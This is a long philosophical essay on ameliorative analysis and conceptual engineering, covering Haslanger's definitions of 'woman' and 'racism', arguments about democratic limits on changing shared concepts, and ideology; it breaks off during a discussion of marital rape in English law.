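# Ameliorative aims and democratic constraints on changing concepts, and whether AI should mirror or lead majority usage

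## What is ameliorative analysis?

Ameliorative analysis is a philosophical method for working out which concept people should use, given legitimate purposes such as justice, rather than which concept they do use. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for the concepts of gender and race. It falls under conceptual engineering, the wider practice of assessing and revising concepts or word meanings for any purpose. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) is the first essay collection devoted entirely to that practice. According to its introduction, the work includes assessing existing concepts, proposing improvements, and trying to put the improvements into effect. A revised concept is one that a reformer proposes to attach to an existing word, and implementation is getting people to adopt it.

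When ameliorative analysis has a political purpose, people in a democracy may well object to somebody else deciding what their words ought to mean. Yet if the concepts most people use grew out of injustice, leaving those concepts unchanged may help the injustice last. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar problem, because they answer questions in words whose meaning people dispute.

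### Words, concepts and things

A word is distinct from the concept it expresses and from the things that concept applies to. The word "dog" has three letters, and English speakers use it to express a concept that applies to certain animals. "Canis familiaris" is a different term for the same animals. A single phrase can also express more than one concept. In Amsterdam, "coffee shop" applies to places that sell marijuana, so a visitor who uses it to mean a place to buy espresso is expressing a different concept.

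Both examples come from Haslanger (2019), in *How Not to Change the Subject*. On her account, having a concept means having a set of abilities. Someone with the concept of a dog can tell dogs from other things, remember facts about them, draw conclusions about them and coordinate with other people over them. The concept applies to all dogs, including past, future and merely possible ones. A vet and a dog owner share the concept, though the vet can answer far more questions about dogs. Two concepts can also apply to exactly the same stuff but serve different purposes, as when we use "water" to group a substance with drinks and "H2O" to group it with chemicals.

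Somebody who proposes to revise "woman" or "racism" usually keeps the word and changes what it applies to.

### Manifest, operative and target concepts

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, pointed out that a person who asks "What is knowledge?" or "What is a woman?" may want any of several things. A conceptual inquiry uses people's intuitions about cases and principles to find out what they take the thing to be. A descriptive inquiry examines what the cases people actually label have in common, often with help from natural or social science. An ameliorative inquiry (the 2000 paper calls it "analytical", a name Haslanger later dropped) examines what the point of the concept is and whether some other concept would serve legitimate purposes better. Ordinary usage and empirical research can't settle this last question, because part of the answer is a decision about what people need to be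 thinking about.

Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, matched each inquiry to a concept and explained the match with a story about her son's school. The school district's rule was that any pupil who arrived after the 8:25 bell was tardy. That is the manifest concept, the one people take themselves to be applying. But her son's teacher did not hand in the Wednesday attendance sheet until after first period and marked anyone who arrived before then as present, so a child who arrived at 8:40 on a Wednesday was not tardy in that classroom. The operative concept is the distinction the teacher's practice actually draws. The target concept is the one the school ought to have, if any, given whatever good reason there is for recording lateness.

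Where the rule and the classroom practice differ, the school could require the teacher to go by the bell, or accept that the practice makes sense and rewrite the rule to match. It could also decide that neither does what a record of lateness should do, and change both.

Observing what people do is not enough to identify the operative concept. At Haslanger's university, a student may receive an "incomplete" for a course only after submitting 80 percent of the work. She imagines that teachers often grant one for less. Strict colleagues would call an incomplete granted at 50 percent a mistake, while accommodating ones would call it a perfectly good example of an incomplete. They would disagree about which cases are model cases and which are errors, and counting cases would not settle that.

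### The definition of "woman"

Haslanger's definition of "woman" is the standard example of the method. In its fuller form, a person S is a woman if and only if:

1. people regularly and for the most part observe or imagine S to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's biological role in reproduction;
2. the dominant ideology of S's society (roughly, the shared meanings that make its injustices look right or natural) marks S, because of those features, as someone who ought to occupy certain kinds of social position, and those positions are in fact subordinate; and
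3. S's having features so perceived and so marked plays a role in S's systematic subordination, so that along some dimension S's position is oppressive.

"Man" has the same definition with male features and privilege in place of female features and subordination.

The first clause concerns how other people perceive someone, so a person can meet it without having a female body and without feeling or acting like a woman. The second clause does not require the ideology to call the positions subordinate. A society that revered mothers but barred them from owning property would satisfy it. The last clause requires real disadvantage, but only in some respect, whether economic, legal or social, so a rich and powerful woman can still count as a woman.

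Haslanger's definition is far from ordinary usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* observes that most speakers appear to treat sex and gender as interchangeable. On Haslanger's definition, a female whom nobody subordinates because of her sex is not a woman. Haslanger accepts this consequence and says feminism should work toward a day when there are no more women, though there would still be females.

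The stated purpose of this definition is to give feminists and antiracists an effective tool against injustice, especially for identifying and explaining lasting inequalities. It also addresses two worries that had made feminist theorists doubt whether they could define women. One was that females of different times, places and classes may have nothing social in common. Haslanger replies that a Chinese woman of the 1790s and an American woman of the 1990s can live under very different kinds of oppression and still both be disadvantaged because of their presumed sex. The other worry was that any definition sets up a norm of the "real" woman that others must meet. The norm in this definition is a position of subordination, which hardly anyone would take as an ideal.

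Haslanger could have coined a new term for people whom society subordinates in this way. She kept "woman" because she wanted readers to see their own identities as shaped by injustice, and a technical term would not have changed how they saw themselves. She also recognised that taking over an ordinary word is risky, and wrote that it has to meet two conditions. The semantic condition is that the word's central functions stay the same. Whether the political condition is met depends on the change's goals, side effects and setting, and on the values behind it. She quotes the writer Trey Ellis, who, in response to an editorial in favour of replacing "Black" with "African-American", described being renamed by people who had decided it "at a cocktail party to which I wasn't even invited". At the end of the paper she offers to use different words if somebody else is determined to have the ones she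 took over.

### Whom the definition leaves out

In *Amelioration and inclusion*, Jenkins (2016) accepts the ameliorative method but raises the most influential objection to Haslanger's definition of "woman". Jenkins argues that a feminist analysis must not marginalise or exclude people who are on the face of it women, and that Haslanger's does this to some trans women. Under the definition's clause about perception, a trans woman counts as a woman if others take her to be female and subordinate her for it, whatever her anatomy, but not if they persistently see her as male, however she lives or understands herself. Kirkland (2019), in *Feminist Aims and a Trans-Inclusive Definition of "Woman"*, describes the excluded group as trans women who do not pass.

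Jenkins proposes two target concepts instead of one. Gender as class is close to Haslanger's concept of gender as a position into which society puts people. Gender as identity concerns a person's own sense of gender. Jenkins holds that feminism needs both equally. Andler replies in *Gender Identity and Exclusion* that these two concepts also fail to include all trans women.

In her chapter of the volume edited by Burgess and colleagues, Haslanger concedes that her definition's exclusion was a mistake and that she could have foreseen some of the harm. She still thinks the category she described is real and worth naming. She concludes that a choice of words may free some people at one moment and deepen the oppression of others in a wider setting. This is a serious admission for the method, because the definition was supposed to be justified by serving justice, and it fell short of that standard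 for a group she had not considered.

### A new meaning or the old one?

Haslanger has given different answers to whether the definition gives "woman" a new meaning or uncovers the meaning it already has. In 2000 she described her priority as revising what people mean, and declined to defend the claim that talk of gender is "really" about subordinate positions. By 2005 she thought that claim could be defended.

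Haslanger's argument draws on semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on the world outside speakers' heads. People used "water" for H2O long before anyone knew chemistry, because they had samples in front of them and meant whatever was the same kind of stuff. Haslanger extends this to social kinds. If speakers anchor "woman" to familiar examples, and a social position is what unites those examples, then the word has referred to that position all along, and speakers who think they are talking about biology have misunderstood their own word. Similarly, most people in a town might believe "evergreen" means a plant with needles, while those who work with plants rightly apply it to holly. On this view, a social analysis of gender is "news, but not conceptual revision".

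The comparison with water is doubtful. Diaz-Leon (2012), in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, argues that the classic arguments about natural kinds lend no real support to setting aside ordinary intuitions about social kinds. Haslanger herself raises the problem that a set of examples usually falls under more than one type. The familiar examples of women may share a social position, but nearly all of them are also female. She tentatively suggests choosing the most objective type that the examples share, but it is hard to see why that would favour social position over anatomy.

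If the proposal does change the meaning, another objection is that a concept that covers different things is a different concept, so the reformer has changed the subject and used the old word to hide it. Haslanger answers by distinguishing two kinds of improvement. In epistemic amelioration, people come to understand better what their concept already covers. In semantic amelioration, what the concept covers changes, and she argues that it can still be the same concept. Standard-setters have fixed the length of the metre at least six times since 1798, using different devices and slightly changing the length, and it is natural to say that the concept of a metre persisted throughout. Marriage is a more political example. On one account, the concept once covered only a man and a woman and now also covers same-sex couples, but it remains the same concept because it keeps its place in the social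 system that organises intimacy and the raising of children.

She offers the marriage story only to show that such a change is coherent, and it does show that. Whether anyone has the power to bring such changes about is a separate question. The story is less helpful as a guide to harder cases. Everyone agrees what a unit of length is for, so everyone can see that a better metre is still a metre. People who argue over "marriage" or "woman" disagree partly about what the concept is for, so an appeal to its function will not persuade someone who thinks it has a different one.

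Haslanger's later account of her project is more modest. In the chapter already mentioned, she writes that in the late 1990s she was taking over everyday words to disrupt people's identification with unjust practices, and was not really trying to analyse meanings. This account fits the 2000 paper best, since she disclaims there any wish to legislate how people speak in all contexts. A definition of this sort can have this effect on the people who read it even if most speakers never adopt it.

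That reading does not defend reformers who want the wider public to change, and the dispute over meaning helps them less than they might hope. Majority usage is how most speakers in a population apply a word at a given time. Most speakers can say "one day no woman will be oppressed as a woman" and mean it as a hope. On Haslanger's definition, the sentence cannot come true while any women exist. So even if she has only revealed what "woman" meant all along, she is asking people to take back things they sincerely say.

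### Two concepts of racism

The word "racism" raises the same questions and is easier to follow through a long argument. On the individual concept, racism is prejudice, in which a person thinks ill of others, or wishes them ill, because of their race. On the structural concept, racism is an arrangement of rules, institutions and habits that keeps producing worse outcomes for one racial group than for another, whatever anyone intends. The structural concept closely resembles the account of oppression that Haslanger takes from the philosophers Marilyn Frye and Iris Young. Young describes deep injustices that arise from the unconscious assumptions of well-meaning people and from bureaucracies and markets working normally.

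The two concepts often apply to the same cases, such as a town where bank managers turn Black applicants away out of contempt. They would differ on a bank that makes no mortgage loans below a certain size because a small loan costs about as much to administer as a large one and earns less. The bank applies the rule to everybody, but past segregation left most Black families in its city in districts where houses are cheap, so the rule excludes Black applicants far more often than white ones. Nobody at the bank wants this result, and the officer who wrote the rule never thought about race. The rule is racist under the structural concept but not under the individual one, though it may be unfair. Two people who agree on every fact about the bank can therefore disagree about whether the rule is racist because they use different concepts.

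A defender of the structural concept could argue, in the style of Haslanger's 2005 paper, that slavery and segregation were always the clearest examples of racism, that what unites them is a structure, and that people who talk only of prejudice have misunderstood their own word. Or the defender could make an ameliorative argument, granting that most people mean prejudice but saying they should mean something else, because a concept limited to motives lets people overlook the lending rule. An opponent could reply that "racist" is useful mainly for blaming people and works best when reserved for those at fault. That reply is also ameliorative, so asking what the concept should be does not by itself favour the reformer.

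Someone might put the lending case to a chatbot. Its language model learns how to use words in two stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and the model comes to use "racism" much as the writers did. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model's answers using written instructions and ratings of sample replies, which can shift its usage toward one concept or the other, whether or not the developer intends it. If the model answers that the rule is racist, it has applied the structural concept, and if it answers that the rule is not, it has most likely applied the individual one. It can also explain both concepts without applying either, but any answer that uses the word to describe the bank relies on some concept of racism.

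## Why should changing shared concepts need democratic consent?

Two people who argue over whether the bank's lending rule is racist can each defend their concept of racism. Their argument does not settle which concept schools, courts and newspapers will use, or who should decide. A democratic constraint requires people who change a concept to be accountable to those who will live with it. People who appeal to such a constraint can have quite different demands in mind.

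### Four readings of the constraint

Suppose that most people in a country use "racism" for prejudice, and that a group of reformers wants them to adopt the structural concept. A critic who calls the reform undemocratic might be making any of these demands:

1. The concept must match majority usage. Reformers fail this test until most people already speak as they do, and by then they have nothing left to reform.
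2. People must be able to vote on the change, directly or through representatives. Shields (2021), in *Conceptual Domination*, gives the example of California's Proposition 8 of 2008, a referendum that turned on whether the concept of marriage can apply to same-sex couples.
3. The change must survive open discussion, in which the people it affects can object and their objections can alter the result. Shields describes a manager who holds regular meetings to hear employees' suggestions, appears to listen carefully, and then ignores all of them. Meetings like that would not meet the demand.
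4. Nobody may have the power to enforce the change, so reformers can spread it only by persuading people.

If a parliament held a year of open hearings, voted for the structural concept and then fined newspapers that kept using "racism" to mean prejudice, it would meet the demands for a vote and for discussion but break the rule against enforcement. A philosopher who publishes an argument for the structural concept and lets readers decide has enforced nothing, but nobody has voted on the proposal and most people will never hear of it.

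Only the demand for majority usage concerns which concept people end up with. The other demands concern how people come to have it, so any concept could in principle meet them.

### Control over concepts as a political choice

Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue in detail against enforcing conceptual change. Philosophers of conceptual engineering usually regret that new concepts are hard to implement. Herman Cappelen, one of the best known, holds that nobody has much control over how concepts change but that reformers should keep trying. Mark Richard compares a new concept to a new gene variant, which may or may not spread through a population.

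Queloz and Bieber answer that people can alter the conditions under which variants compete. For example, when factory soot darkened the trees in coal-polluted areas, birds picked off the pale peppered moths and the dark ones became common. Societies can also control concepts far more directly, by giving one body authority over a set of terms and then training and licensing the people who use them. The World Health Organization does something like this when it revises the International Classification of Diseases, which helps clinicians, insurers, regulators and drug companies change their terms together.

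A society can therefore partly decide how much control anyone has over other people's concepts. Queloz and Bieber ask what would follow if a society created a power that could make people quickly adopt any concept, in any area of life. They give a liberal argument and a democratic argument against creating such a power.

### A power that others can capture

The liberal argument begins with the fact that people can engineer concepts for the worse. In George Orwell's *1984*, the designers of the official language strip the political sense from "equal", so that "all men are equal" can only mean that everyone is the same size or strength, which is plainly false. Victor Klemperer, who chronicled the language of Nazi Germany, described a real case. For twelve years, Nazi propagandists used newspapers, radio broadcasts and schoolbooks to reserve the vocabulary of heroism more and more for military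 daring, without needing to issue a definition. Afterwards, Klemperer kept meeting young people who sincerely wanted to repair their education but still thought of heroism in the Nazi way without realising it.

Any institution strong enough to give a whole society better concepts could also give it worse ones. Here Queloz and Bieber draw on the political theorist Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear." Shklar thought history showed that some officials will act lawlessly and brutally most of the time unless something stops them, so she argued that politics should put preventing the worst abuses ahead of achieving the best society. Walzer, in *On Negative Politics*, describes the state on this view as a shield that protects people even from its own agents, and connects the view to Shklar's escape from the Gestapo.

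This form of liberalism requires only a memory of what powerful people have done, not a theory of natural rights or an ideal of personal autonomy. Queloz and Bieber take from it the rule that institutions should have only as much power as people are willing to risk seeing in the wrong hands. Power over everyone's concepts fails that test even if its first holders are wise, because it will outlast them. The rule also covers private power, since Shklar's basic division is between the weak and the powerful, not between private citizens and the state. Queloz and Bieber apply the rule even to a society whose concepts already oppress people, because they think those who benefit from the oppression would probably capture the new power.

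Queloz and Bieber argue that a well-designed concept can leave people only one reasonable conclusion. If its designers list the features a government happens to have and make those the criteria for "legitimate", people who apply the concept will have to conclude that the government is legitimate. This is a reply to the objection that imposing concepts is milder than imposing beliefs, because people who are taught what "legitimate" means can still decide that their government isn't.

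The liberal argument is about standing powers, which a successor can inherit or a rival can seize. Haslanger's 2000 paper on gender created no such power. Readers who disliked her definition of "woman" could ignore it, and a less scrupulous philosopher could not later take over her position and make people comply. The argument therefore gives no reason to object to proposals like hers, however far they depart from ordinary usage.

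### Consent as a product of power

The democratic argument is mainly about the concepts people use to judge those who govern them. A democratic government needs the consent of the governed, and people give or withhold it by using their concept of legitimacy to judge how the government uses its power. A body that controlled which concepts people adopt would control this one too, and could then produce the consent that ought to restrain it. Queloz and Bieber call this "the engineering of consent", a phrase from the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays, and hold that consent produced this way is not real consent.

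Citizens could learn to call a government legitimate if it keeps the streets safe and raises incomes. Suppose their government then postpones an election for the third time. They check the crime figures and their payslips, find nothing wrong, and sincerely conclude that the government is legitimate. Nobody has threatened them or lied to them about the facts.

Queloz and Bieber assume the premise about consent without defending it, and not every theory of democracy rests on consent. Their argument is only slightly weaker without it, because any theory in which voters hold their rulers to account requires voters to have standards that the rulers did not choose for them.

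An obvious remedy is to let voters direct the body that controls concepts. Queloz and Bieber take this seriously because they think people can reasonably disagree about what a concept should achieve and which concept would achieve it. Nobody can reliably foresee what effects a concept will have once it spreads. For example, nationalist and antisemitic movements that Nietzsche abhorred used his idea of the *Übermensch*. The historian Samuel Moyn has argued that even the concept of human rights made global inequality worse, by drawing attention to whether people have enough and away from how much more others have. If experts cannot settle such questions, a vote by elected representatives looks like a fair way to decide them.

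Queloz and Bieber imagine a society with open elections, majority rule and a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering that can largely determine the terms in which people think. They grant that the ministry's instructions could start out fully democratic. In the first year, citizens choose among concepts using ideas they picked up from parents, newspapers, churches and one another. But by the next election, they are judging the government, and the ministry itself, partly in terms the ministry has taught them. Those terms may distort their idea of their own interests or of what is politically possible. After several rounds, a vote for the ministry mostly reflects how effectively it has shaped the way voters think.

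An ordinary bad law does not have this effect, because citizens can still think it bad and vote to repeal it. Voters who approve such a ministry give up some of the independence that made their approval worth having, so a vote cannot replace the rule against enforcement.

The feedback is dangerous only where the concepts bear on politics. A ministry with power over only the word "planet" would not weaken anyone's ability to vote it out. Queloz and Bieber also accept that other reasons can outweigh the ones their two arguments give. They think a society could have good grounds for making concepts slightly easier to change, even if it became slightly less liberal and democratic as a result.

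### Medicine, law and schools

Queloz and Bieber accept central control in some professions. Two doctors who discuss a patient have to mean the same thing by the name of a disease. Lawyers in one jurisdiction need shared legal concepts, and a recognised authority has to be able to change them for everyone at once. Even there, Queloz and Bieber want three checks:

- The body in control should have power only within a particular domain.
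- It should say openly that it is changing a concept.
- It should be accountable, for instance because members can vote its leaders out.

The checks support one another. People outside the domain still think in terms that the body does not control, so they can judge what it does.

An episode that Shields describes shows why openness matters when officials define a shared concept. In August 2002 Jay Bybee, a US assistant attorney general, signed a memo on the meaning of "torture". It counted physical pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or even death. Official policy banned torture, but this narrow definition let interrogators use methods that many people regard as torture. The public learned of the memo only after someone leaked it in June 2004. The legal scholar David Luban later told Congress that the memo left out an obvious precedent,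 in which American courts convicted law officers for waterboarding prisoners. Luban did not believe that such capable lawyers could have written it in good faith.

Shields says that if Luban is right, Bybee and his colleagues were engaged in conceptual domination, which is using institutions to impose a view of a concept because it suits one's interests rather than because one has inquired into which view is best. That objection depends on motive, so it does not apply to a reformer who sincerely wants the best concept. Queloz and Bieber's arguments apply even to that reformer, because they count against the power to enforce a concept, regardless of what the person with that power intends.

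Shields also partly answers the question of who should have a say. Molecular biologists may decide what counts as the death of a cell without consulting anyone else. Every speaker is entitled to take part in a referendum about marriage. The hard cases are words such as "racism", where there are real experts but the word's meaning affects everyone's lives.

Schools are a harder case than medicine. Teachers pass on the concepts of earlier scholars to children who mostly have no choice about attending. Queloz and Bieber accept this for arithmetic and geometry but reject anything as heavy-handed for political concepts, because a liberal democracy should leave people free to understand liberty, equality and justice differently from the state. But schools also teach history and civics, and no teacher can explain what an election is for without some concept of legitimacy. Queloz and Bieber admit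 that they cannot draw a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable influence. They say people would have no concepts left if they had to give up every one that spread partly through someone's power.

### Persuasion without a ministry

Christian Nimtz, a philosopher who has developed a method for implementing conceptual changes, accepts most of this for the sake of argument. But he denies that it proves Queloz and Bieber's claim that liberal democracy is in tension with the very ambition to make such changes easy to implement. He thinks they have shown only that control from the top is dangerous, and he says reformers have other ways to change how people speak.

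Nimtz's own method relies on social norms, as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri understands them. On her account, people follow a social norm because they believe that the people they look to for guidance follow it and think others should too. For example, villagers may keep up an inconvenient hygiene routine because their leaders do and expect them to. Only a few people need to be convinced of the norm on its merits, as long as the others look to those few.

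Suppose that a campaigner wants people to stop applying the word "accident" to crashes caused by drunk drivers. Nimtz's procedure has four steps:

1. Find a group that accepts the new rule or leans towards it, and that most speakers look to on the subject or could come to look to. Road safety researchers and traffic police might do.
2. Convince the members of that group that people ought to follow the rule. They will then follow it themselves.
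3. Convince most other speakers to take the group as their guide on this word, and tell them that its members follow the rule and think others should.
4. Convince those speakers that the group has good reasons for its view, and count on this to bring them to comply.

The last step greatly reduces the persuasion needed, because it is easier to convince people that somebody else's view is reasonable than that it is right. A driver who has never thought about the word may decide that the researchers probably know what they are doing, and start saying "crash". No authority orders the change, and the group that people look to could even be an informal network of neighbours.

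Nimtz then describes a "dark" version, which spreads a norm by social punishment. The campaigner gathers people who agree on the rule and agree that everyone ought to defer to them about it. They follow the rule themselves and come to treat any breach as intolerable. They present themselves to the public as the proper authority and make sure everyone knows that they find breaches intolerable. Finally, they credibly threaten to publicly shame anyone who breaks the rule or looks elsewhere for guidance. In the example, a local reporter who writes "accident" out of habit would face a campaign of humiliation on every available channel.

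This version also needs no ministry, and Nimtz thinks it may often work better than persuasion. Its users do not have to show that the change is good. Nimtz concludes that it fails liberal and democratic standards, even though a particular campaign might happen to spread a better concept.

### How far the reply succeeds

Nimtz is right that an argument against a ministry doesn't count against implementing conceptual change in general. But the practical disagreement is small, because Queloz and Bieber say they want to keep conceptual change difficult by making it require persuasion, which Nimtz's four steps do. Queloz and Bieber do have to give up the suggestion that anyone who looks for an easier method is already heading towards the ministry.

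But the persuasive method is harmless partly because it can fail. Drivers can decline to take the researchers as their guide, or find their reasons weak. A campaigner who could rely on the four steps to make people adopt any concept would have the power that worries Queloz and Bieber, even without holding government office.

Nimtz does not expect the method to work everywhere. Political camps disagree about what "liberal" means, for example, and he concedes that there is no group both sides look to. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* (Gibbons 2022) adds that people can have good reasons of their own to obstruct a conceptual reform, even when they understand it. "Woman" and "racism" seem to be like "liberal" in these respects. If so, persuasion through a trusted group is least likely to succeed with the words that ameliorative philosophers most want to revise, and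 social punishment will look most attractive in those cases.

Kitsik, in *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, argues that reformers who convince only an influential few have not consulted everyone else whose thinking they mean to change. Those people could reasonably feel that the reformers have interfered with their right to govern their own beliefs, even if the change does them good. Kitsik holds that consulting people requires offering them the revised concept, explaining its purpose and how it is meant to affect their thinking, and leaving them free to refuse it. Relying on influential people also invites a charge of elitism.

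Nimtz answers that his procedure gives everybody reasons, although it does not try to convince everybody of the same thing. This answer works well if the researchers explain in public why they no longer say "accident", because a driver who then defers to them is like a patient who trusts a doctor. It works poorly for a campaigner who quietly gets newspaper editors to change their style guides so that readers will pick up the new usage without noticing. Kitsik accepts that other considerations can outweigh her objection and that full consultation would be hard. A reformer could hardly reach a whole population with arguments, let alone convince it. Even people who decide to use a word in a new way may still be guided by the old concept.

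The dark procedure also shows that the rule against enforcement has to cover more than governments. But the rule cannot forbid all social pressure. Nimtz expects that even a campaign conducted entirely by argument would succeed partly because people worry about standing out. *Conceptual economics contra conceptual engineering* (2026) claims more generally that concepts exist only because people keep creating, reproducing, contesting and policing them, and that no reformer can stand outside this work and design concepts for everyone else. If that is right, people are always correcting one another's words, and no society can be free of such pressure. The rule must then be a matter of degree, depending on how much a person who refuses the new usage stands to lose, and whether the pressure comes from many independent people or from a few who can coordinate it. An employer who dismisses people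 for using the word "accident" might be enforcing usage in a way that should worry a democrat, while a friend who winces at the word is not.

### Dispersed power and majority usage

The part of Queloz and Bieber's case that remains gives a strong reason to keep power over concepts dispersed, especially concepts that people use to judge the powerful. It does not support the view that people should use words as the majority does.

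Counting how people use a concept now does not show how they came to use it that way. Klemperer's young Germans had grown up when newspapers, broadcasts and schoolbooks used the Nazi concept of heroism. If most of their generation shared that concept, it passed the test of majority usage, even though it had spread through the kind of power that Queloz and Bieber want to prevent.

Dispersed power doesn't guarantee good results either. Queloz and Bieber doubt that open competition always favours the concepts people really want, now that social media networks and bot farms take part. They wonder whether bad concepts might drive out good ones, as bad money is said to drive out good. They want power dispersed because concentrated power is dangerous, and that reason holds even if the majority is often wrong.

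The rule against enforcement also protects people who disagree with the majority. If a government fined newspapers for using "racism" in the structural sense because most citizens use the word to mean prejudice, it would be enforcing a concept just as much as a government that imposed the structural sense. Under Queloz and Bieber's arguments, reformers may keep using their concept and trying to persuade others, who remain free to reject it.

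## Do democratic constraints keep unjust concepts in place?

If reformers may change concepts only by persuasion, they have to persuade people whose existing concepts may be part of the injustice. Suppose that only men have been able to vote, sit as judges and write the law books, and that these men settled what "rape" means. Reformers now propose a wider meaning. Most people who learned the narrow one will find no rape in the cases the reformers describe and conclude that the reformers are exaggerating. Nobody has bribed or threatened these people, but they refuse because of what an unjust society taught them, so a rule that requires their agreement protects the injustice.

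This objection relies on the same idea as the democratic argument against a Ministry of Conceptual Engineering. Queloz and Bieber hold that citizens' approval of such a ministry does little to justify it once the ministry has shaped the terms in which they judge it. If so, approval of subordination should also do little to justify it when centuries of subordination have shaped that approval.

The objection is strongest against the demand that concepts match majority usage. Votes and open discussion give reformers a chance to change a concept, though they must argue in terms that put them at a disadvantage. A rule that only forbids enforcement lets reformers speak as they like, but the old concept stays in use until enough people change their minds.

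### Ideology as shared meanings

In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, Haslanger (2021) explains why correcting false beliefs with evidence may not be enough. People coordinate using a web of public meanings, which she calls a "cultural technē" and which includes symbols, stories and default assumptions as well as the meanings of words. In a classroom, for example, a blackboard and a desk mark the front, so students who walk in know where to sit and who will do most of the talking. An ideology is a cultural technē that organises people in unjust ways or stops them from recognising or creating things of value.

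These meanings are not beliefs, though people may form beliefs because of them. A man can sincerely believe that women are his equals and still stay in his chair after dinner while his wife clears the table. Everyone there, including his wife, knows who clears the table. An argument for equality may change nothing, because he already agrees with it.

Haslanger takes from the French Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser the idea that schools, families, churches and the media draw people into social roles mostly without force. At school, children learn to read and count, and also learn the manners that suit the jobs others expect them to do. People who accept the norms of their role as binding are its "good subjects", who, in Althusser's phrase, "work all by themselves". Haslanger describes them as fluent. They may take a practice so much for granted that they do not notice it is a practice,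 or that people could do things differently.

Other people are fluent in a practice but unhappy with it. Some feel a vague dissatisfaction, and some can explain exactly what is wrong but go along anyway, because resisting would hurt them or because everyone else has settled on the existing terms. The practice may also give them benefits such as skills and the company of people in the same position. Agreement from people like this is weak evidence that an arrangement is just.

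Asking what people need, rather than what they think, does not avoid the problem. Adam Smith counted as necessities whatever custom makes it shameful for even the poorest respectable person to go without. By that standard, leather shoes were a necessity for both sexes in England but only for men in Scotland, where the poorest women could walk barefoot without disgrace. Haslanger (2020), in a draft of the same chapter, asks why Scottish men needed shoes and Scottish women did not. If an official had asked those women what they lacked, they might well not have mentioned shoes.

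### More voices and more reflection

An obvious remedy is to bring the people who suffer under a practice into the discussion. Haslanger thinks this is important but not enough, because people can learn from experience how a practice works without learning what is wrong with it or what would be better. For example, a woman who has been married for thirty years knows far more than a bachelor in Parliament about what marriage demands of wives, but she may see those demands simply as what wives do. The people a practice harms also won't easily agree among themselves, because some have built their self-respect on the role that critics attack.

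Haslanger claims that some groups are so deeply complicit in some practices that they need a way to see their situation afresh, such as the group discussions that feminists called consciousness raising. She does not claim that oppressed people generally fail to see their oppression, and she cites the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who argues that Black feminist thought puts into words a consciousness that Black women already have.

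This argument is also a problem for reformers. *Theories of Ideology* discusses the worry that if ideology is everywhere, it also affects any attempt to evaluate it. A reformer therefore can't assume her own judgement is free of ideology. But the same worry applies to the majority's judgement, so it doesn't restore the majority's authority.

Careful reflection may not protect against unjust concepts any better than majority opinion does. Many moral philosophers test their views by reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose that a lawyer in 1750 accepts the principle that intercourse without consent is rape, but also judges that a husband who forces his wife is not a rapist. He could resolve the conflict by giving up the judgement, but everyone he respects shares it. He decides instead that a wife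 consents at her wedding for the whole of the marriage. His views now fit together better, and he is more confident of all of them.

In her draft, Haslanger calls this a status-quo bias. She is criticising the version that John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon recommend, in which a person adjusts only moral principles and moral judgements, alongside undisputed factual claims. She accepts that the widest version, which includes all of a person's beliefs, is the best anyone can aim for, but she wants people to carry out moral inquiry together. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* also defends a broader method as a way to check the influence of bias on intuitions. Such a method would help the lawyer if it led him to ask why he trusts this judgement and whether the people he learned it from had anything to gain by it, but he would keep the judgement if he saw no reason to ask.

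The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson doubts that argument alone does much against bias of this kind. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she examined the American movement to abolish slavery and concluded that traditional philosophical arguments, including the Golden Rule, had largely been ineffective. Slaveholders knew the rule that they should treat others as they would want to be treated, but it did not settle whether they had to apply it to the people they enslaved.

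### Missing concepts and lost arguments

The people a practice harms may also lack the words to object to it, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. *Hermeneutical Injustice and the Problem of Authority* (Romdenh-Romluc 2017) describes it as harm to a social group that arises because its culture's shared means of interpretation are skewed towards the experiences of more powerful people. A member of such a group cannot make sense of her own experience, or cannot communicate it, because the shared concepts were formed without people like her. For example, before American feminists began to speak of "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, a woman whose boss kept touching her had no generally accepted name for what he was doing. She might have called it flirting, or said nothing. A democracy cannot easily correct a wrong that its citizens have no way to report, because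 no candidate will campaign on it and no committee will ask about it.

Once the word exists, people argue about what it covers. Podosky's *Agency, Power, and Injustice in Metalinguistic Disagreement* examines such arguments, in which the speakers agree on the facts but dispute which concept a word should express. Two friends who disagree over whether a vodka drink is a martini can argue on equal terms. But when a sous-chef says that cows are not food because they are persons, and the head chef replies that in her restaurant they are food, the sous-chef answers "Yes, chef" because he could lose his job.

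Podosky objects only to some inequalities of this sort. A medical intern should normally accept a senior doctor's use of a medical term, because the doctor knows more. The inequality is unjust when one speaker has more control because of prejudice about the other's social identity. In Podosky's main example, a woman tells a man that his brushing up against her was sexual harassment. He tells her not to be so sensitive, since it was far too trivial to count. People at their workplace regard men as more objective than women, so she begins to doubt her understanding of the term. If she gives way, she may feel she owes him an apology and make herself keep working somewhere unsafe. A woman who has absorbed the same stereotype about herself may never raise the matter, and the man then prevails without having to argue.

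Podosky (2021), in *Barriers to Change, Possibilities for Resistance*, argues more generally that unjust power often distorts disputes over meaning, and that it tends to favour dominant speakers and existing ways of classifying things. Even a discussion open to everyone may therefore go mostly one way. But Podosky argues chiefly from invented conversations and does not measure how often dominant speakers win. They sometimes lose, as when "sexual harassment" became a legal term in many countries although plenty of powerful men thought the complaint absurd.

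### Rape within marriage in English law

For more than 250 years, English lawyers generally held that a man could not rape his wife. The judge Sir Matthew Hale gave the reason in a treatise published in 1736, sixty years after his death. By marrying, he wrote, "the wife hath given herself up in this kind unto her husband", and she could not take this back. According to the House of Lords' *R v R* (1991), no earlier English commentator had made a similar statement, and no reported case examined it for over 150 years. Textbook writers still repeated it in 1803 and 1822, and lawyers came to accept it as part of the common law, the law that English judges develop through their decisions.

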